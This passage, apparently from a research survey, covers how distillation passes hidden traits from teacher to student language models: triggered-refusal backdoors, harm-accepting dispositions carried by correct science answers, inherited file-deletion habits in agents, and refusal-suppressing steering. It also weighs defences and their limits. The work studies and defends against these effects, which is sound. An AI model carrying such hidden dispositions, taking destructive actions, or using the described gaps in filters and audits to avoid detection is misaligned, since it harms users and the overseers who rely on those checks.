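| Drift penalty, owl preference, Llama | 17.8% | 0.6% | 4.3 points |
| Liminal training, numbers, five models | +3.0 | +0.2 | Not reported |
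| Liminal training, mathematics traces, five models | +3.3 | +0.9 | 0.8 points |

Results for liminal training varied around the averages. On mathematics traces, Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points of accuracy, and Gemma 3 4B still became 4.1 points more likely to name the animal, compared with 13.3 points without liminal training. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the model's layers were both less reliable. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, liminal training mostly delayed the transfer. It reduced the student's accuracy on digits, the hidden trait, only from 55.3% to 49.0%, because learning sped up again as the penalty faded.

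Another approach tries to discover an unknown trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while useful skills should vary with the task. They therefore look for the direction in the weights with a large average change and little variation:

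$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets. If three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along one direction and by 2, 5 and 8 along another, the second direction has the larger average. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the method picks the first. Developers can amplify the change along that direction to see what the trait is, then remove it. In tests on seven new tasks, the method found and suppressed animal preferences with almost no effect on task performance.

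The method requires a separate training run for every dataset. It always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and a harmless habit that the teacher shows everywhere, such as a polite tone, would produce the same kind of result. A person therefore still has to decide whether what it finds is a problem. Egan and colleagues have shown that the method works for animal preferences, which are much simpler than misalignment.

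A developer can also repair a student afterwards. Askin and colleagues distilled already misaligned students from an aligned teacher on harmless prompts. All three training methods returned the students to nearly the original model's level of alignment. This repair requires another round of training and a teacher the developer has good reason to trust.

Choosing a teacher from a different model family than the student's avoids most of the transfer of traits through sampled text, but it rules out self-distillation and the usual way of merging specialist models.

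## Teacher dispositions and hidden behaviours in ordinary task data

A student can still inherit some traits from a teacher in another model family. Tang and Yen's *Imprinting*, from October 2026, describes students that trained only on correct answers to science questions and still moved towards their teacher's attitude to risk, even when the two came from different developers. Tang and Yen call this effect imprinting. Their training data is much closer to normal practice than number lists are.

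### Harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers

Tang and Yen made two opposite teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a change to a system has a 2% chance of causing injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead.

The original model and both teachers were tested on ManagerBench, where a model in charge of an operation chooses between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. Neither teacher changed significantly on tests of knowledge, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the difference.

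Both teachers and the original model then answered science and technical questions. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 questions that all three had answered correctly, so the training sets had the same questions and only correct answers. None contained a harmful request or a refusal. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench cases in which each student avoided harm. The last column is the gap between students of the two opposite teachers, calculated before rounding.

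| Teachers made from | Student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
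| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

With the Qwen teachers, the effect is large and repeatable. Two more training runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. The table shows the largest of the three gaps for each model.

The Mistral teachers passed on much less than the Qwen pair, and the difference between them hardly showed in Granite. The Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, compared with 31.4 for the Qwen pair, so their smaller difference explains little of this. Tang and Yen did not find the cause.

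According to the paper's summary, the harm-accepting teacher reduces harm avoidance. That is true compared with a student of the original teacher, but Granite and Ministral both ended up slightly more cautious than before distillation. Learning from any version of Qwen3-32B made them more cautious, but the harm-accepting version had a much smaller effect. A developer who compared those students only with their starting points would have seen an improvement and approved the teacher.

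The harm-avoiding teacher passed on a disposition that most developers would want. Its students avoided harm 7 to 13 percentage points more often than students of the original Qwen teacher, but they also became more cautious when nobody was in danger. In scenarios that put only property at risk, Granite pursued its goal 94.7% of the time before distillation and 81.7% afterwards.

The disposition also passed to the students when the teachers only scored text the students had written. In this on-policy version, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite, averaged over three runs. Granite and Qwen split text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared their probabilities over stretches of text that began and ended at the same places in both.

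### Masking, rewriting and later training

As with number lists, divergence tokens account for part of the effect. They made up about 2% of the two teachers' answers and were mostly ordinary words and symbols. For example, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the other teacher's.

When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training loss, Granite's gap fell from 23.5 points to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it. Qwen2.5's gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6, which is less convincing because one of its runs with all positions included had a gap of only 18.7. Accuracy on science questions did not change significantly.

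Paraphrasing the teachers' answers did not remove the gap either. Before any distillation, each of the three student models rewrote the answers, and all three then trained on each rewritten set. In all nine pairings of paraphraser and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more cautious than the student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was 3.7 points when Ministral learned from its own paraphrases and 26.5 points when Qwen2.5 learned from Granite's.

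The rewriter also had a large influence. Training on the original teacher's answers made Qwen2.5 avoid harm 14.5 points less often when Ministral had paraphrased them, and 18.6 points more often when Granite had. Granite had been less cautious than Qwen2.5, so the student did not just become more like the rewriter. A developer who paraphrases data to clean it is in effect adding a second teacher, whose influence is hard to predict.

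Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students afterwards with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. One version used general safety examples, and the other used trade-offs like those in ManagerBench. The table again gives the percentage of cases in which the student avoided harm.

| Student | Later training | Taught by original | Taught by harm-accepting version | Difference |
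|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General safety | 52.1 | 39.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trade-offs | 54.0 | 38.9 | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7 | 28.1 | 16.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | General safety | 72.5 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Trade-offs | 62.6 | 55.0 | 7.6 |

Later training raised harm avoidance in every case, but a difference between the teachers always remained, and its importance depended on the student. Granite's harm-accepting version ended far more cautious than its ordinary version had been before the extra training, while Qwen2.5's never reached its ordinary version's earlier level. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 responses from the same safety collection instead reduced harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% in all four students.

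Changing the mixture of training data worked better for Qwen2.5 than later training did. When half of its training answers came from the original teacher and half from the harm-accepting one, the student avoided harm in 47.4% of cases, about as often as a student taught only by the original. Granite needed three quarters of its training answers to come from the original teacher. Mixing teachers might therefore weaken an unnoticed trait, if the other teachers don't share it.

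### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusals

The harm-accepting disposition affects how a teacher writes in general, while a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared how well a backdoor and a broader change pass to students.

Some teachers got extra training on a benchmark, and others learned to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The students were two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 2 and 4 billion. Each had a teacher from its own family. The students learned from either text or logits, on either number lists or 3,000 ordinary questions. None of this training data contained examples of the triggered refusal. The table gives averages over the four students, and the refusal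 column also averages over four triggers.

| Training signal | Gain on GPQA Diamond (points) | Gain on ARC-Challenge (points) | Refusals when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.2% |
| Text, number lists | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| Logits, number lists | 1.9 | 1.9 | 9.9% |
| Text, ordinary questions | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.3% |
| Logits, ordinary questions | 4.8 | 2.5 | 31.0% |

All four kinds of training improved benchmark performance on average. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests, but students that learned from text refused no more often than untrained models. Training on logits passed on much more of the refusal behaviour. The highest refusal rate was 85.5%, for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma student with a trigger that earlier researchers had designed to survive distillation. With the other three triggers, the same student refused 41.5% to 46.0% of the time.

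The evidence is stronger for the backdoor result than for the benchmark result. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 4.8 points is fewer than ten questions, and most results come from one training run. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points from the number lists of the benchmark-trained teacher, but it also gained 2.0 from those of a teacher with no benchmark training, a difference of three questions. On the larger ARC-Challenge test, the same student gained 6.3 points with the benchmark-trained teacher and lost 2.6 with the other, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance. The Gemma students hardly changed on ARC-Challenge.

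The GPQA teachers had trained on the benchmark's test questions, so any gain their students inherited would overstate the students' ability. But the ARC teachers trained on separate practice questions, so their students may have picked up a genuine skill.

### Why broad tendencies pass more easily

Suppose $q_0$ is an ordinary teacher and $q_1$ is the same teacher with a hidden behaviour. If $q_1$ writes answers to prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the average evidence in those answers that $q_1$ wrote them, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, is

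$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_1(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,q_0(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

A broad tendency adds a little to every term. If each answer contributes 0.01, 3,000 answers add up to 30, which corresponds to odds of about ten trillion to one, even though no single answer needs to look suspicious. In *Imprinting*, the harm-accepting teacher's answers contained about 11 divergence tokens each.

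If the backdoor is perfect and no prompt contains the trigger, every term is zero. The two teachers then produce identical distributions of answers, so no student could learn the backdoor from them, whether it trained on text or logits.

Real backdoors are imperfect, because training a teacher to refuse in one situation slightly changes its other outputs. If it raises the probability of a refusal on ordinary prompts from one in a million to one in 10,000, there is still a 74% chance that 3,000 sampled answers would contain no refusal. The change would therefore probably be absent from the data of a student trained on text, but it could appear in every answer if the student were trained on logits.

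That does not explain how the student learns to refuse only when triggered. Matching many small changes in the teacher's outputs may also reproduce the weight changes that caused them, as in Cloud and colleagues' theorem. With the most transferable trigger, students of the same size as their teachers refused 69.0% and 85.5% of the time, and smaller students refused 19.0% and 56.5% of the time. The smaller students cannot have started from their teachers' weights, so the theorem does not explain their results.

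A behaviour that a teacher rarely shows can also affect the rest of its outputs. The harm-accepting teacher's disposition affected the wording of its answers to science questions, even though those questions did not ask it to weigh a goal against a risk. A developer needs to know whether the change to the teacher affects its ordinary outputs, and cannot tell that from how often the behaviour appears.

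Askin and colleagues had a broadly misaligned Llama teacher score the reference answers supplied with a set of mathematics problems, rather than write its own. The student's rate of misaligned answers still rose from 6.7% to 21.8%, as one would expect if the teacher's misalignment affects its probabilities on almost any text.

*Inherited or Learned?* reports mixed evidence on backdoors. It compares how often a student refuses when it sees the trigger with how often it refuses when it sees other odd strings. With no triggered prompts in the training data, students from three families showed no difference, which fits the explanation. But these students had trained partly on logits, which passed on backdoors in the other study. The two studies also used different triggers, training settings and scoring. *Inherited or Learned?* counts only refusals in the teacher's exact words. Mansurov and colleagues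 found that exact matching gave 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time in its own words.

When 150 of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, students often learned the backdoor, some of them without a teacher. If the trigger always appeared in the same place, Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher distinguished it from other strings nearly as well as distilled students did. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student learned the backdoor only with a teacher. So students easily learn a trigger condition once the training data contains examples of it, and checking only the teacher would not stop someone who can tamper with the data.

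### Deletion habits in agents

An agent acts through tools, so an inherited habit can do damage directly. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something or close an account. The teacher then generated 400 traces for harmless tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. The researchers discarded every trace that named a destructive tool or contained a word related to deletion.

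The students were tested on ambiguous tasks, such as deciding whether to delete a suspicious file, archive it or flag it for review. In the first test, the student only wrote a plan. In the second, it could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. Teacher and student were both Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Plans with a destructive first action | Simulations ending in destruction |
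|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to take reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the rise in the first test came from students learning to commit to one action at once, which they also learned from the harmless control teachers. In the second test, where the agent could investigate before acting, the deleting teacher's student still caused destruction about three times as often as the reversible teacher's.

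Results varied greatly between training runs. The three students behind the 35.5% average chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of plans. Transfer to another model family is uncertain for the same reason. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one of the three was at only 3.6%. The study also tested habits in shell commands, but in its most realistic test the habit appeared in only 2 of 26 tasks.

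A language model checked the filtered traces for any hint of deletion and found only one more to remove. Removing it and retraining did not lower the average rate, and raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, which again shows how unstable these results are.

The filter may itself have passed on information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's traces but almost none of the control teachers', so whole kinds of task disappeared from the training data. A reviewer could approve every remaining trace and miss the pattern in the removed ones. Filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger Qwen models, where the filter kept most of the data.

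Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students did not inherit the behaviour. This is weak evidence for the distinction between broad and conditional behaviour, because the teacher responded to the trigger only 18% to 64% of the time.

The teacher trained to take reversible actions passed this preference on to its student. On tasks that called for deletion, the student chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The student had become too cautious for these tasks, although many developers would want an agent to archive files before deleting them. The filter had left reversible actions in the traces, so the student may have learned the preference through ordinary imitation.

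When the prompt explicitly forbade destructive actions, the deleting teacher's students nearly always complied, although one group took a destructive action in 14.1% of cases.

### How much passes as the teacher gets worse

A teacher's safeguards can be slightly weaker than normal or almost absent. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of the damage reaches the student at each level. They weakened two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a steering vector that suppresses refusals, and had each one answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Copies of the original models then trained on those answers. The transfer ratio is

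$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{steered teacher} - \text{unsteered teacher}}$$

Each term is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded. The control student was trained on the unsteered teacher's answers. The ratio is like retention, but it uses the control student, not the untrained model, as the student's baseline, which removes the effect of fine-tuning itself.

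| Steering strength | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

König and colleagues describe a sharp threshold in Llama and a smoother rise in Qwen. The Llama student stayed safe for longer. If it had inherited as large a share as the Qwen student did at a strength of 0.15, about 17 of the harmful requests would have succeeded instead of 5. But there are no measurements between the Llama teachers at 45% and 94%, so the change could be more gradual than it looks. The strongest setting also made 19% of that teacher's responses to the harmful requests incoherent.

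Between the last two settings, the Qwen teacher's rate rose by 9 points and its student's rose by 19. Once a teacher answers nearly every harmful request, its score can't get much worse, but the underlying change can keep growing and affect its other answers more. Two teachers with similar test scores can therefore produce quite different students.

König and colleagues did not steer the teachers in random directions as a control, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the teacher in general. They also trained only one student at each setting and studied only students that started from the same model as their teacher.

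### Checking the data, the student and the teacher

Inspecting the training data can catch behaviour that is visible in it, such as wrong answers, harmful advice and dangerous tool calls. In *Inherited or Learned?*, keeping triggered prompts out of the data was enough to stop an ordinary backdoor in all three families. Inspection gives little protection against broad dispositions, which passed from teacher to student through correct science answers, paraphrases and filtered agent traces.

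More technical checks of the data look promising, but they need something to compare the data with. Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients from training on a steered teacher's data were correlated with the steering vector, which could help a developer who already suspects a particular trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that whether one can calculate the amount of transfer before training the student depends on where the trait is in the training signal.

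Testing the student is the most direct check, because it measures the behaviour the developer cares about. Testing only refusals is a common mistake. In Tang and Yen's experiment, tests with harmful requests did not consistently distinguish the students of the two opposite teachers, but ManagerBench did. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports a similar difference between tests for students trained on number lists from a teacher with an "evil" prompt. The students' rate of unsafe judgements rose from 2.0% to 33.7%, but the students were about as likely as before to begin their answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

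Traits can also move in different directions, and an overall safety score could hide these changes. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares students of a reasoning model with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the students gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. In one privacy test, however, the students leaked information in 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the others.

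Test results also depend on the wording of the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a Qwen3-32B student trained on answers that another model wrote under a special system prompt. When the test included that exact prompt, 17.0% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for the original Qwen model. *Inherited or Learned?* reports that some Gemma teachers responded to a trigger almost anywhere in a request, but their students responded only when it was in the positions where it had appeared in their training data. An auditor who tried the trigger elsewhere would have missed most of the backdoor, and the student would have seemed safer than its teacher.

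If a student passes 300 tests drawn at random from some kind of situation, its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The tests provide almost no evidence about how the student would respond to a trigger that none of them contains.

It also helps to train a second student for comparison, either from an ordinary teacher, to see what distillation does by itself, or on the same prompts without a teacher, to see what came from the data. Each comparison needs several training runs, since one of Dang and colleagues' three students, on its own, would have made the deleting teacher look fairly harmless. This may be affordable for a small model but is expensive for a large one.

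Examining the teacher can reveal a problem before anyone pays for that training. A developer who ran ManagerBench on Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher would have found the disposition immediately. But a teacher's behaviour does not show how much of it a student will inherit. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes eight teachers that differed only in their random seed and all showed the same trait in every test. After a filter removed visible signs of the trait from their data, between 1.5% and 96.5% of the data remained, depending on the teacher.

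A developer with access to the weights can also look for a trait in a model's internal activations, using a simple classifier called a probe. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* applies a probe to a chain of models in which each one taught the next. The probe's reading dropped sharply after the first step and then declined slowly, and in the tenth generation it was still 57.5% of the original teacher's level. A probe may therefore detect a trait that behaviour tests miss, but the developer has to know which trait to look for, and a reading does not show that the model will ever act on it.
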